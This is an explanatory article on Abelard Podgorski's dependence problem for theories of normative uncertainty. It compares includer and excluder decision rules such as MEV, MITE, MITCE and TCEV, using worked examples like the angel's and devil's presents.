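# Podgorski's dependence problem for theories of normative uncertainty

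## Two kinds of uncertainty, and how one can depend on the other

The dependence problem is an objection to most of the rules that philosophers have proposed for deciding what to do under uncertainty. Abelard Podgorski raises it in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (*Mind*, 2020). He argues that nearly all existing rules, including those that take moral doubt into account, give unacceptable advice to people whose beliefs about the facts depend on their beliefs about what is good or right. He thinks the rules that take moral doubt into account can easily be repaired and the rules that ignore it cannot, so the problem counts against philosophers who think that only uncertainty about the facts matters.

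Podgorski separates the two kinds of uncertainty with three characters. Penny, a poker player, must play or fold without knowing whether her opponent holds aces or is bluffing. Danny, a doctor, must decide whether to give a patient a drug that may cure or kill. Ginny, a gourmet, is choosing between chicken and falafel and does not know whether animals have moral status. Penny and Danny have descriptive uncertainty because they don't know a non-evaluative fact, about a hand of cards or the effect of a drug. Ginny's uncertainty is normative. She could know everything about how the chicken lived and died and still be unsure whether eating it is wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give a similar case in *Moral Uncertainty*. Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do but not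 how much she owes to distant strangers.

Normative uncertainty is broader than moral uncertainty. A person can also be unsure which theory of rational choice is correct, or what makes their own life go well. Podgorski means his argument to cover prudence as well as morality.

### The objective and the subjective ought

If the drug will in fact cure the patient, there is a sense in which Danny ought to give it, whatever he believes. This is the objective ought, which is what an agent should do given how things are. The subjective ought is what an agent should do given their uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates how sharply the two can differ with a well-known case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint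 without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. Objectively, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Yet it seems plain that she should prescribe A, even though she knows A is not the best of the three drugs.

The usual explanation of this verdict is expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, we assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the agent's credence in the outcome (a degree of belief from 0, certainly false, to 1, certainly true), and add up the products. The encyclopedia entry assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death, and treats the partial cure from A as certain. With a credence of 0.5 that B is the cure, prescribing B has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. C also has an expected value of 0, while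 A has 90. Jill should choose A because avoiding an even chance of death outweighs a small loss in the quality of the cure.

This sum uses credences and values. Jill can take the values for granted, but Ginny can't, because she is unsure about the value of the outcome.

"Uncertainty" is also ambiguous between the credences an agent actually has and the credences that their evidence supports. Most of Podgorski's argument covers both readings, and only one of the replies he considers requires choosing between them.

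### Includers and excluders

Philosophers disagree about whether doubts like Ginny's bear on the subjective ought. Pamela Robinson's *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, a reply to Podgorski, calls the two sides includers and excluders. Includers hold that both normative and descriptive uncertainty are relevant to what an agent subjectively ought to do, while excluders hold that only descriptive uncertainty is. For an excluder, what Ginny ought to do depends on her beliefs about the chicken and on what morality in fact requires, but not on her credence that eating it is wrong. The best-known includers are Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The main excluders are Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden.

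Other authors label these views differently. Podgorski's "N-subjectivists" are includers and his "D-subjectivists" are excluders. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, contrasts "Uncertaintism" with her own "Actualism", and Christian Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* contrasts "metanormativism" with "first-order externalism". Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, defends what he calls "normative externalism". Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, uses "subjective" for the ought that excluders accept and "super-subjective" for the includers' version.

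Includers think the reasons for having a subjective ought in Penny's and Danny's cases carry over to Ginny's. The most intuitive reason is risk. If Danny gives the drug while thinking that it will probably kill, he is reckless even if the patient recovers, and Ginny seems to run a similar risk if she orders the chicken while thinking it likely that eating meat is deeply wrong. Includers also appeal to guidance. Penny cannot tell whether her opponent is bluffing, so telling her to call if and only if he is doesn't help her; she needs a rule that takes her credences as its input. Telling Ginny to follow the true moral theory looks equally unhelpful. The last reason is that the objective ought is a poor guide to blame. Nobody would blame Danny for withholding a drug that he had good reason to fear, even if it would have worked, and includers say that reasonable ignorance about morality deserves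 the same allowance.

Excluders think the analogy fails. Weatherson compares two people, Carla and Martha. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Martha wants a steak. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and is nearly sure that it is permissible, and Weatherson stipulates that she is right. Both have a perfectly safe alternative, since Carla can leave out the sweetener and Martha can order tofu. Weatherson holds that Carla does something seriously wrong if she pours from the bottle, but that Martha does nothing wrong in eating the steak. He admits that this view is not especially intuitive.

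The case for it rests largely on four objections to the includers:

- Weatherson charges them with a kind of fetishism, because someone who hedges against moral error must be moved by a concern for rightness as such, and not by the things that make actions right or wrong.
- Harman argues that if includers were correct, a person in the grip of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, and that such people are often to blame.
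- Hedden argues that no principled method exists for comparing amounts of value across theories. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one theory counts total happiness and the other counts average happiness, and both sets of numbers go into the sum as they stand, the total view wins unless the agent is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure of the average view.
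- There is also a threat of regress, since someone unsure which moral theory is true may be just as unsure which rule for handling that doubt is correct, and so on upwards. Tarsney thinks that includers can stop the regress, but only by allowing that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about it.

Podgorski calls these challenges forceful and does not try to answer them. He makes a separate argument, which starts from a feature of people's beliefs that both sides had mostly overlooked.

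### Conditional credence and dependence

A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. Someone might have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow, but 0.8 on the supposition that the barometer falls tonight. P(D | T) is the credence in D given T. Where the credence in T is above zero, P(D | T) equals the credence that D and T are both true, divided by the credence in T. An overall credence is a weighted average of conditional ones. If exactly one of two theories, T₁ and T₂, is true, P(D) = P(T₁) × P(D | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(D | T₂).

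Dependence, in Podgorski's sense, occurs when supposing that a normative theory T is true changes how likely one takes a descriptive claim D to be, so that P(D | T) differs from P(D).

Most pairs of normative and descriptive beliefs are independent. Learning that utilitarianism is true would not change Podgorski's confidence that a certain policy would raise GDP. Learning that the policy would raise GDP might make him think better of the policy, but it would not change his credence in utilitarianism. In such cases, he says, normative uncertainty is "quarantined" from the descriptive facts, and P(D | T) is the same as P(D) for every theory T. He thinks the literature had tacitly assumed a quarantine everywhere, at least for rational agents. The standard book on the subject partly supports him, since MacAskill and colleagues generally assume, for simplicity, that the agent is certain of the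 descriptive facts. Such an agent has no descriptive uncertainty that could depend on normative beliefs.

Podgorski argues that beliefs about morality can affect beliefs about the world, because some beings respond to reasons. Anyone who tries to predict what such a being will do must draw on their own views about what there is reason to do. The assumption that neither inquiry could affect the results of the other is understandable, since people find out about the world by observation and experiment, and about morality by reflecting on their intuitions or by some sort of rational insight.

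His starkest examples are religious. Suppose someone is convinced that a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful being made the best possible world, but is unsure whether a variety of intelligent species makes a world better. If an argument in value theory persuaded them that it does, they should become more confident that there is intelligent life on other planets. Or suppose they believe this being rewards the good and punishes the wicked after death, but are unsure whether a person who lies to spare others pain is good or wicked. What they expect to happen to the liar will depend on which moral theory they favour.

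Podgorski's everyday example supports his argument better than the one about the theology of alien life, which probably troubles few excluders. He imagines a friend, Ulrikke, who is wiser and better than he is and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. He doesn't know what she has concluded, and he is unsure himself which cause is worthiest. One moral theory favors relieving the suffering of the poor, and another favors helping the proletariat overthrow the owners of the means of production. He would expect to find her at the homeless shelter if he learned that the first theory was true, and among the local communists if he learned that the second was.

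Podgorski gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the structure. Suppose the agent's credence in each theory is 0.5. Ulrikke is wise but fallible, so suppose the chance that she is at the shelter is 0.8 if the first theory is true and 0.1 if the second is. The agent's overall credence that she is there is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

| | Relieving poverty is worthiest | Revolution is worthiest | Overall |
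|---|---|---|---|
| Ulrikke is at the shelter | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ulrikke is elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A second friend turns up at the shelter on 45 per cent of Saturdays, whatever the worthiest cause may be. Podgorski's credence that this friend is at the shelter is also 0.45, and his credence in each theory is still 0.5. The second friend's table would differ from the first's only in the four inner cells, which would read 0.225, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.275.

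This kind of dependence also runs in both directions. If Podgorski walked past the shelter and saw Ulrikke inside, his credence in the first theory should rise from 0.5 to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.89. Moral testimony works the same way, since the descriptive fact that a trusted person said something changes the hearer's credence in a moral claim. Podgorski notes that philosophers dispute whether people should form moral beliefs on testimony, but the prediction about Ulrikke doesn't require anyone to defer to her.

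None of this is obviously irrational. Podgorski believes that Ulrikke tends to get such questions right, so his uncertainty about the right answer makes him uncertain about where she is. That belief is an ordinary descriptive one, so he isn't deriving a fact from a value. If he knew what she thought, his own moral views would no longer help him predict her movements, but he doesn't know, and people are often in that position. To keep the two kinds of uncertainty independent, he would have to think her no likelier to go to the shelter if relieving poverty is the worthiest cause than if revolution is, which amounts to denying that her moral judgement is any good. The only alternative is to say that he should never have been uncertain between the theories, which is a much bolder claim about rationality.

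Excluders can accept that dependence exists. Harman allows that moral credences can matter in one way, by giving an agent warrant for beliefs about their non-moral situation. An excluder can therefore accept the figure of 0.45 and ignore where it came from. Harman discusses a case of dependence in a footnote, five years before Podgorski's paper. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a green button. Arthur has bad moral views, so he infers that the button does one of several things that are in fact wrong. Harman's Actualism implies that he should not push it, and she accepts this result while granting that it might seem bizarre.

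Arthur's case is troubling in a way that Ulrikke's is not. Suppose that Podgorski only wants to return Ulrikke's umbrella, and that finding her is worth the same to him on either theory. Then his overall credence of 0.45 is all he needs, because averaging over the theories one at a time gives the same expected value. The inner cells of the table matter when the theories that shape an agent's beliefs about the facts also disagree about how good those facts would be, as in Podgorski's cases of a present from an angel and a present from a devil.

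## The angel's and the devil's presents: why standard rules fail, and Podgorski's repair

Podgorski's main example is a pair of cases about a woman named Heloise. In both, what she expects to find in a box depends entirely on which theory of value is true, and the theories disagree about whether finding it would be good.

### The two gifts

In Podgorski's case Angel's Present, an angel brings Heloise a birthday present and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good and what is bad. She wonders whether to open the present. In Devil's Present, a devil who is just as honest and just as well informed about value tells her that something very bad will happen if she opens it.

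The choice looks easy so far, but Podgorski then adds a detail that he thinks should make no difference. Heloise shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two rare creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Opening the box will release whichever one is inside. Heloise, an ethics professor, has narrowed the theory of value down to Theory A and Theory B, and she has a credence of 0.5 in each. According to Theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of +1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2. Theory B reverses these values. Leaving the box shut has a value of 0 on either theory. Theory A is true, though Heloise doesn't know it.

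The angel's box must therefore contain an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true. For the devil's box it is the other way round. Her credences in the possible combinations, with the value of opening the box in brackets, are:

| | Angel's gift, A true | Angel's gift, B true | Devil's gift, A true | Devil's gift, B true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azzip in the box | 0.5 (+1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (−2) |
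| Buzzip in the box | 0 | 0.5 (+1) | 0.5 (−2) | 0 |

For each gift, her overall credence that the box contains an azzip is 0.5.

For example, A could be hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure, and B could be preference utilitarianism, which values the satisfaction of preferences. Releasing an azzip would then produce one net unit of pleasure and two of frustrated preferences. Releasing a buzzip would produce one net unit of satisfied preferences and two of suffering.

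Podgorski puts both theories on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt is possible. He thinks this is fair because it only helps includers. Excluders use only the true theory's values, so their difficulty with the case doesn't depend on comparing the two theories. He also chooses theories that rank acts by their consequences, mainly because the standard rules are easiest to apply to them. He thinks similar cases could be built for other kinds of theory.

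### The easy answer

Objectively, Heloise ought to open the angel's gift, which contains an azzip, and leave the devil's alone, since it contains a buzzip. Podgorski thinks it is almost as obvious that she subjectively ought to do the same, and he calls this the easy answer. The weak version of the easy answer is that she ought to do this in some interesting subjective sense of "ought", and the strong version is that she ought to in every such sense. He accepts both, but his argument against excluders needs only the weak one.

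The usual reasons for having a subjective ought all support the easy answer. Whichever theory is true, opening the angel's gift turns out well and opening the devil's turns out badly, so opening the angel's is not a gamble. We would blame Heloise for opening the devil's gift. She can also follow the easy answer without knowing which creature is in the box.

Podgorski also derives it from a principle he calls KO→S, which says that if an agent knows for certain that she objectively ought to do something, then she subjectively ought to do it. The subjective ought is meant for people who can't tell what they objectively ought to do, so it would be odd if it conflicted with what someone knows she objectively ought to do. Heloise is certain that either A or B is true, and in both cases she objectively ought to open the angel's gift. She can therefore be certain that she objectively ought to open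 it, and by KO→S she subjectively ought to open it too.

The principle has an exception for disjunctive acts, acts of the form "do this or that". Podgorski's example is Derek Parfit's Miners Puzzle, but Jill's case shows the same thing. On some views, she knows that she objectively ought to prescribe drug B or drug C, yet she should prescribe A because she can't tell which of B and C to pick. Heloise doesn't have this problem, because there is only one way to follow the advice to open the box.

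Three related principles give the same result. According to Idealization, we should do something if we know that it is what we subjectively ought to do if we were fully informed and reasonable. According to Deference, we should do what we know a fully informed and reasonable version of ourselves would advise, and according to Regret, we should do what we know such a version would regret our not doing. Podgorski treats these as rules of thumb. Idealization has at least one clear exception, because we often need to gather information and a fully informed person never does.

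### Why excluders cannot give the easy answer

Podgorski's argument against excluders can be set out as follows:

1. Heloise's credences about what opening the box would release are the same for both gifts.
2. The same theory of value is true in both cases.
3. If only descriptive uncertainty matters, what she subjectively ought to do depends only on those credences and on the true theory.
4. So if only descriptive uncertainty matters, she should treat the two gifts alike.
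5. There is an interesting subjective sense in which she should not treat them alike, because she ought to open the angel's and leave the devil's shut.
6. So it is not true that only descriptive uncertainty matters.

The argument is valid, and the first two premises are part of the story. The fifth is the weak easy answer. The third is less secure than it looks, because Heloise also has descriptive beliefs about who brought the box and what they told her, and these differ between the cases. Robinson's reply considers redescribing the choice as one about trust.

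The standard excluder rule is Maximize Expected Value, or MEV. An agent should choose an act φ with the highest expected value, where

EV(φ) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | φ) × V(Oᵢ).

Here P(Oᵢ | φ) is the agent's credence that outcome Oᵢ will follow if she does φ, and V(Oᵢ) is the value of that outcome on the true theory. For either gift, the expected value of opening it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it shut is worth 0, so by this rule Heloise should leave both shut. That is right for the devil's gift but wrong for the angel's.

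Changing the numbers or the attitude to risk doesn't help. If a buzzip were worth only −0.5 on Theory A, opening either gift would have an expected value of +0.25, and Heloise should open the devil's as well. She would open neither gift under a more cautious rule and both under a bolder one, but no rule that uses only these credences and the true values can separate them.

### Why most includer rules fail too

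One might expect includers to do better, since they take Heloise's doubts about value into account. Most of their rules fail in the same way. The best known is Maximize Inter-Theoretic Expectation, or MITE, which Hedden named and considered "the only game in town" for includers before he rejected it. Podgorski finds versions of it in Lockhart, in Ross, and in a paper by MacAskill and Ord. An agent should maximize

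ITE(φ) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × EVᵢ(φ),

where P(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ and EVᵢ(φ) is the expected value of φ if we use that theory's values. We already know that EV is −0.5 for both gifts on Theory A. On Theory B it is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1, which is also −0.5. For both gifts, then, ITE = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and Heloise should again leave both shut.

This sum goes wrong because it gives the buzzip a weight of 0.5 when calculating the value of the angel's gift on Theory A, even though Heloise is certain that the angel's box contains no buzzip if A is true. It gives a quarter of the total weight to "A is true and the box contains a buzzip" and another quarter to "B is true and the box contains an azzip", but she has ruled out both.

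My Favourite Theory, another includer rule, doesn't average across theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version on which an agent should do something permitted by a theory in which she has the most credence. Podgorski points out that this theory must handle descriptive uncertainty, or the rule would ignore that uncertainty. Heloise has equal credence in her two theories, but it doesn't matter which she picks, because opening either gift comes to −0.5 on both.

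The problem also affects a very weak principle called Dominance. Under Dominance, an agent ought to do φ if every theory in which she has some credence implies, given her descriptive uncertainty, that she ought to do φ. Both theories imply that Heloise should leave the angel's gift shut, so Dominance implies this too.

This is surprising because Dominance sounds so safe. MacAskill and colleagues also think there is an important consideration against choosing an option that every theory you find credible forbids when they all permit an alternative. But "forbids" can mean two things. If we ask what each theory implies about the facts as they would be if that theory were true, both theories favour opening the angel's gift. If we ask what each implies given Heloise's overall credences about the box, both favour leaving it shut. The two readings give different verdicts only when there is dependence,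 which may be why the difference was easy to miss.

### The repair

According to Podgorski, all these rules fail because they use Heloise's descriptive and normative credences separately, if they use her normative credences at all. Each set of credences is the same in both cases, which differ only in how the two kinds of uncertainty are related.

Includers can put that relationship back with conditional credences. Whenever a rule asks what follows from a particular theory, the agent should use her descriptive credences conditional on that theory. Applied to MITE, this gives Maximize Inter-Theoretic Conditionalized Expectation, or MITCE:

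ITCE(φ) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × CEVᵢ(φ), where CEVᵢ(φ) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | φ & Tᵢ) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ).

The only change is from P(Oⱼ | φ) to P(Oⱼ | φ & Tᵢ). If A is true, the angel's box certainly contains an azzip, which A values at +1. If B is true, it certainly contains a buzzip, which B also values at +1. The sum for opening the angel's gift is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. For the devil's gift, it is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. So Heloise should open the angel's gift but not the devil's.

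The same change works for the other includer rules. My Favourite Theory becomes the rule of doing what your favourite theory permits, given your credences conditional on that theory. Dominance now compares options under each theory using your credences conditional on that theory, so it supports the easy answer. It doesn't need a common scale of value, because each theory ranks opening the angel's gift above leaving it shut. Podgorski adds that MacAskill's proposal to treat theories as voters can use the same repair, if each theory votes according to its conditionalized ranking.

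Sepielli's 2009 rule, that agents should maximize expected objective value, needed no repair. The agent considers claims about how acts compare objectively, such as "opening this box is better than leaving it shut". She multiplies her credence in each claim by the value the act would have if the claim were true, and adds the results. Heloise is certain that opening the angel's gift is better by 1. She doesn't have to calculate each theory's expected value from her overall credences, the step where MITE loses the information.

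Includers give up very little by accepting the repair, since the old and new rules agree whenever normative and descriptive beliefs are independent. Podgorski sees no reason for an includer to resist the change, and it is hard to think of one. Excluders can't adopt the repair directly, because it weights the results by the agent's credence in each theory. They could conditionalize on the true theory alone, but Podgorski considers that proposal separately and rejects it.

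### Averaging over facts and theories together

We can also understand MITCE as a single expectation over pairs of a fact and a theory. If the choice isn't evidence about which theory is true, P(Tᵢ) × P(Oⱼ | φ & Tᵢ) is the agent's credence that Tᵢ is true and Oⱼ will happen if she does φ. Multiplying each of these joint credences in the table above by the value in brackets and adding the products again gives 1 and −2. Podgorski mentions this way of handling dependence, but prefers conditionalizing because it also works for rules that don't use expected values.

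This makes it less clear that every includer who recommends maximizing an expectation is committed to MITE. MacAskill and colleagues' default rule is a form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. They generally set descriptive uncertainty aside. Without it, MITE, MITCE and the single expectation are the same rule, so most of their arguments don't depend on which one they mean.

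Most work on descriptive and normative uncertainty together has addressed a different question. Dietrich (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, shows that "maximize expected value" has several possible meanings when an agent faces both. The standard form takes each theory's evaluation of an option, including its descriptive risk, and averages these evaluations. The ex-post form averages the values of final outcomes across every combination of outcome and theory. The ex-ante form combines both kinds of uncertainty into one gamble over amounts of value, and averages the theories' evaluations of that gamble. The reverse form treats uncertainty about each outcome's value as a gamble, uses the theories to evaluate it, and then averages over outcomes.

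In Dietrich's example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two risk-averse theories. One option has a certain outcome, which is worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option has an even chance of an outcome that both theories value at 4 and an outcome that both value at 0. Because the theories are risk-averse, each values this second option at 1 rather than its average of 2.

| Form of the rule | Only the value is uncertain | Only the outcome is uncertain |
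|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 |

Dietrich proves that all forms agree if and only if the agent is certain that the correct theory values a risky option at the expected value of its outcomes. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, likewise conclude that the forms recommend different decisions except under a particular condition.

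As Dietrich defines them, none of these forms solves the dependence problem. They all multiply the probability of a fact by the probability of a theory to get their joint probability, which is correct only if the two are independent. Heloise's theories are risk-neutral, so all four forms assign −0.5 to both gifts. Dietrich and Jabarian list Podgorski's paper in their references, but Jabarian's doctoral thesis, *Opérationnaliser l’incertitude morale* (2023), which builds on the article, still uses the product. Replacing the product with the agent's joint credences would be enough to fix the ex-post form, since the result is the single expectation just described.

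### A fallible angel and uneven credences

Podgorski's cases are extreme in two ways, because the angel is never wrong about value and Heloise's credences are evenly split. Podgorski doesn't work out what happens without these features, but the calculations are short.

Suppose that the angel is right about value with probability r, whichever theory is true. Conditional on A, Heloise's credence that the box contains an azzip is r, so the conditionalized expected value of opening it is r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−2) = 3r − 2. The figure is the same conditional on B, so the ITCE of opening the box is also 3r − 2. Opening the gift is therefore better than leaving it shut when r is above 2/3. A wise friend who chose good presents 80 per cent of the time would be reliable enough, since opening their gift would have an ITCE of 0.4.

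Her overall credence in an azzip stays at 0.5 whatever r is, so ITE stays at −0.5. The two rules agree only at r = 0.5, where the angel's judgement is no better than a coin toss. In effect, MITE treats every adviser as that unreliable. An angel with r = 0 is wrong every time, and opening its gift has the same ITCE as opening the devil's, −2. When r is below 1, Heloise no longer knows that she objectively ought to open the box, so KO→S doesn't apply. But it still seems wrong for her to ignore how reliably her adviser tells good from bad.

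If the angel and the devil are infallible again and Heloise's credence in Theory A is p, then her credence that the angel's box contains an azzip is also p, and her credence that the devil's does is 1 − p. Since A is true, the expected value under MEV is 3p − 2 for opening the angel's box and 1 − 3p for opening the devil's. The same method gives the figures for MITE.

| Credence in A | MEV: angel's, devil's | MITE: angel's, devil's | MITCE: angel's, devil's |
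|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4, +0.4 | +0.04, −1.04 | +1, −2 |
| 0.3 | −1.1, +0.1 | −0.26, −0.74 | +1, −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | +1, −2 |
| 0.8 | +0.4, −1.4 | +0.04, −1.04 | +1, −2 |

The first premise of Podgorski's argument holds only when p is 0.5, because otherwise Heloise's credences about the contents differ between the gifts. MEV can then distinguish the gifts, but not always correctly. At p = 0.2, it recommends opening the devil's gift and leaving the angel's shut, which is worse than treating them alike. MITE never recommends opening the devil's gift, but it recommends leaving the angel's shut whenever p is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

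Some excluders may not mind the result at p = 0.2, because Heloise is then confident in a false theory, much like Harman's Arthur, and expects the angel's box to contain a creature whose release would in fact be very bad. That defence is harder to give at p = 0.6, where Heloise leans towards the truth and knows that the angel's gift is good. Under MEV, the gift's expected value is still −0.2, so she should leave it shut.

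## Four defences of the view that only descriptive uncertainty matters

Excluders can respond to Heloise's case in four ways. They can accept that she should leave the angel's gift unopened, change the credences that go into the calculation, deny that her uncertainty is rational, or argue that includers face the same problem elsewhere. Podgorski discusses the first three, and Tarsney the last.

### Caring about suffering instead of rightness

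The easy answer assumes that Heloise should respond to her knowledge that the angel's gift is good. Some excluders reject this assumption on grounds unrelated to dependence. They rely on the charge of fetishism, and hold that a decent person cares about what makes acts right or wrong, such as suffering (concern *de re*), and not about rightness itself (concern *de dicto*). Michael Smith argued in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children, and that being motivated only to do whatever is right is a fetish. Weatherson's objection to includers builds on Smith's argument, and Weatherson adopts what Dan Moller calls the "extreme view", on which we never need to take moral risk into account.

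The standard example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he is obliged to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he protects Jim out of friendship and compassion. Many people think Huck deserves praise for this, although Holton asks in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* whether philosophers have correctly identified the motives in the story.

If Huck should ignore his belief about what is right, perhaps Heloise should too, even though her belief is true and his is false. On this view, such beliefs should not motivate anyone. Suppose that Theory A is hedonistic utilitarianism. Heloise thinks each box has an even chance of releasing a creature that causes two units of suffering, and a compassionate person would hesitate to open either box, whoever brought it. Excluders can then reject KO→S on independent grounds, because it requires people to act on their moral knowledge.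 Podgorski thinks this is probably their best reply.

Podgorski points out that the dependence problem also arises for prudence and rationality, and that the charge of fetishism may not extend to them. This has little force against Weatherson, who already extends the charge to prudence. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Andrew Sepielli (2016) recounts Weatherson's example of Bob, who is almost sure that visiting an art gallery would do him no good but gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this small credence gives Bob no reason to go, and that a concern for his own well-being as such would be unhealthy.

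Podgorski's next answer is stronger. Huck's case may show that people should not act only on their beliefs about rightness, but excluders need the much bolder claim that such beliefs have no bearing on what someone ought to do. Podgorski imagines a version of Heloise who divides her credence between two false theories, neither of which gives weight to suffering or anything else that really matters. She sees nothing at stake that could arouse her compassion. Excluders must still say that she should be indifferent to knowing that opening the angel's gift would be good.

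The bold claim also makes it hard to explain why moral inquiry matters. Sepielli thinks that we sometimes ought to think harder about a moral question just because the answer is uncertain, as medical researchers ought to keep studying a supplement while its effects are unknown. Weatherson agrees that moral deliberation is good practice, and describes it as an attempt to systematise and reconcile our values. Sepielli replies that this explains at most why deliberation is sometimes right, and not why uncertainty should make it right even for people whose views happen to be correct.

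Podgorski's best answer is to rebuild the cases without using rightness or goodness. Suppose that Heloise is unsure which of two theories of fairness is true, and that on each theory, releasing one of the creatures is fair and releasing the other is deeply unfair. The angel and the devil both understand fairness perfectly. The angel says that opening its gift would be fair, and the devil says that opening its own gift would be unfair. Heloise's credences about the creatures are again the same for both boxes. Podgorski thinks we can do the same with cruelty, respect, loyalty or well-being. It is much harder to call someone a fetishist for wanting to avoid cruelty, and we would naturally describe Huck's own motive as not wanting to harm or betray his friend.

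Weatherson allows that the charge of fetishism does not extend to "thick" moral properties, such as cowardice, which describe an act as well as evaluating it, but he thinks other considerations can easily outweigh a small chance of displaying a minor vice. Sepielli objects that being a murder or a severe wrong is also a thick property and is hard to outweigh. Heloise's case is stronger still, because she is certain that opening the devil's gift would be unfair, and we can make the unfairness as serious as we like.

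The version about well-being is less secure, since Weatherson's view of Bob suggests that people should care about the components of a good life rather than well-being as such, but the versions about fairness and cruelty are enough. To resist them, an excluder would have to say that decent people respond only to wholly non-evaluative features of the world, such as pleasure and pain, and Huck's case does not come close to showing that.

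Sepielli also argues that people who hedge against moral error need not be thinking about rightness. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can care about the suffering itself, though less than someone who is sure. This may mean that Martha isn't guilty of fetishism if she orders the tofu, but it doesn't lead to the easy answer. Suppose Heloise cares half as much about pleasure as a convinced hedonist, and half as much about satisfied preferences as a convinced preference utilitarian. Releasing an azzip produces one unit of pleasure and two of frustrated preferences, so she gives it a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. A buzzip also comes to −0.5. She would leave both gifts shut, as MITE recommends. To treat them differently, she has to care about whether the outcome is good or fair, and not only about pleasure and preferences.

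Includers who want the easy answer must therefore defend that sort of concern or deny that bad motives matter here. Sepielli does both. He argues that a bad motive doesn't show a norm is false, because people can do what they ought to do for a poor reason. Even if it were fetishistic of Heloise to open the angel's gift because it is good, it wouldn't follow that she ought to leave it shut.

### Using credences conditional on the true theory

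Excluders could instead keep the easy answer and change their rule. Two anonymous referees suggested to Podgorski that excluders could borrow his repair but conditionalize only on the true theory. Under the resulting rule, Maximize Truth-Conditionalized Expected Value, an agent should maximize

TCEV(φ) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | φ & T) × V(Oᵢ),

where T is the conjunction of all true normative theories and V(Oᵢ) is the value of the outcome according to T. Conditional on Theory A, which is true, Heloise is certain that the angel's box contains an azzip and the devil's a buzzip. Opening the angel's gift therefore has a TCEV of 1 and opening the devil's has a TCEV of −2, as the easy answer requires. The rule agrees with MEV whenever normative and descriptive beliefs are independent.

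This isn't strictly an excluder rule, since it uses credences that are conditional on a normative theory. But it preserves the spirit of the view, because two people who differ only in how they divide their credence between normative theories will never differ in what they ought to do.

Podgorski's counterexample is a case called Huck, Tom, and the Good Book. Huck is very confident that property rights are inviolable, and his friend Tom is equally confident of hedonistic utilitarianism, which is in fact true. Both believe that a neighbour has locked away a book containing all the moral truths, and Tom suggests stealing it to settle the argument. Huck knows that Tom will be very pleased if the book supports him. If it doesn't, Tom will go on a rampage and cause distress in the town. Nothing else is at stake.

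Suppose, for illustration, that Huck has a credence of 0.9 in the property view and 0.1 in hedonism, and is certain that the book is accurate. On hedonism, Tom's pleasure is worth +1 and the rampage −20. On the property view, stealing the book is worth −10 whatever Tom does next. Leaving the book alone is worth 0 on both views.

| Rule | Value of stealing the book | What Huck should do |
|---|---|---|
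| MEV | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.9 | Refuse |
| MITCE | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9 | Refuse |
| TCEV | 1 × 1 = +1 | Steal it |

MEV counts only pleasure and suffering, and Huck expects the theft to cause a great deal of suffering. MITCE takes account of his belief that theft is wrong. But if hedonism is true, the book is certain to please Tom, so the rampage does not count under the truth-conditionalized rule. Even if Huck were so confident in the property view that his credence in hedonism was only 0.001, he should still steal the book under this rule, despite being 99.9 per cent sure that doing so would bring misery to the town.

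Podgorski finds this extremely counterintuitive, but his main objection is that stealing the book would be unintelligible from Huck. If Huck refuses, we can explain his refusal by his wish to do the right thing or by his compassion for the townspeople. We could explain his agreeing if he were a sadist or wanted to do wrong, but the rule is meant for well-motivated people. To agree, a well-motivated Huck would have to imagine each moral theory in turn and then act as if one that he finds implausible were true. Podgorski thinks that a subjective ought must at least prescribe behaviour that would make sense from a rational and well-motivated person.

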